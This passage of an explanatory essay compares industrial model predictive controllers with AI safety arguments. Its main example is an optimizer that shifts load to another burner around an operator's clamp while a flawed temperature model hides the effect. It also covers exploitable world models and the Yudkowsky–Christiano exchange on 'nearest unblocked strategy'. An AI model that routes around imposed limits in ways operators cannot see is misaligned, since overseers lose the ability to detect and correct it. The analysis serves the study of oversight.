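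The model behind a limit can be wrong too. Suppose nobody can measure the first tube's temperature, so software calculates it from the fuel flows. The model assumes burner 1 warms the tube by 1 degree per unit, but the real figure is 2. The display shows 5 degrees of cooling when the tube has cooled by only 2.5. The optimizer used more of burner 1 partly because the model understates its effect on the tube. If the temperature could be measured, feedback could correct the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy, or way of acting, scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If small reversals don't matter, the model is safe up to some planning horizon. The result covers simplified problems with finitely many states, and it shows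 that a bad choice exists, not that an optimizer will make it.

Operators also see the optimizer's new moves and can always take over, unlike the programmers in Yudkowsky's story, whose AI eventually becomes too capable for them to edit. But the move that causes an unwanted result may look like ordinary control, and if nobody measures that result, operators have nothing on the screen to connect the move to. An operator is likely to catch a workaround within the shift if the controller is small and the results are measured, but with dozens of free MVs and an unmeasured result, the workaround could last as long as the clamp.

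Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's article that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes one thing and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks doomed. Yudkowsky replied that the problem arises in any system that maximizes over a rich domain. Industrial MPCs have the form Christiano thought unlikely, and plants have run them for decades. The approach works there because engineers chose the variables, measured most of the results that matter and left a person in the control room. An operator's improvised clamp may have had none of that preparation.

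The article *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* leaves open whether a system could instead learn the general rule from examples of patches. Plants already have such examples in their records of clamps. If operators keep clamping the same burner whenever the feed is heavy, an engineer can ask them why and may learn which CV the controller is missing.
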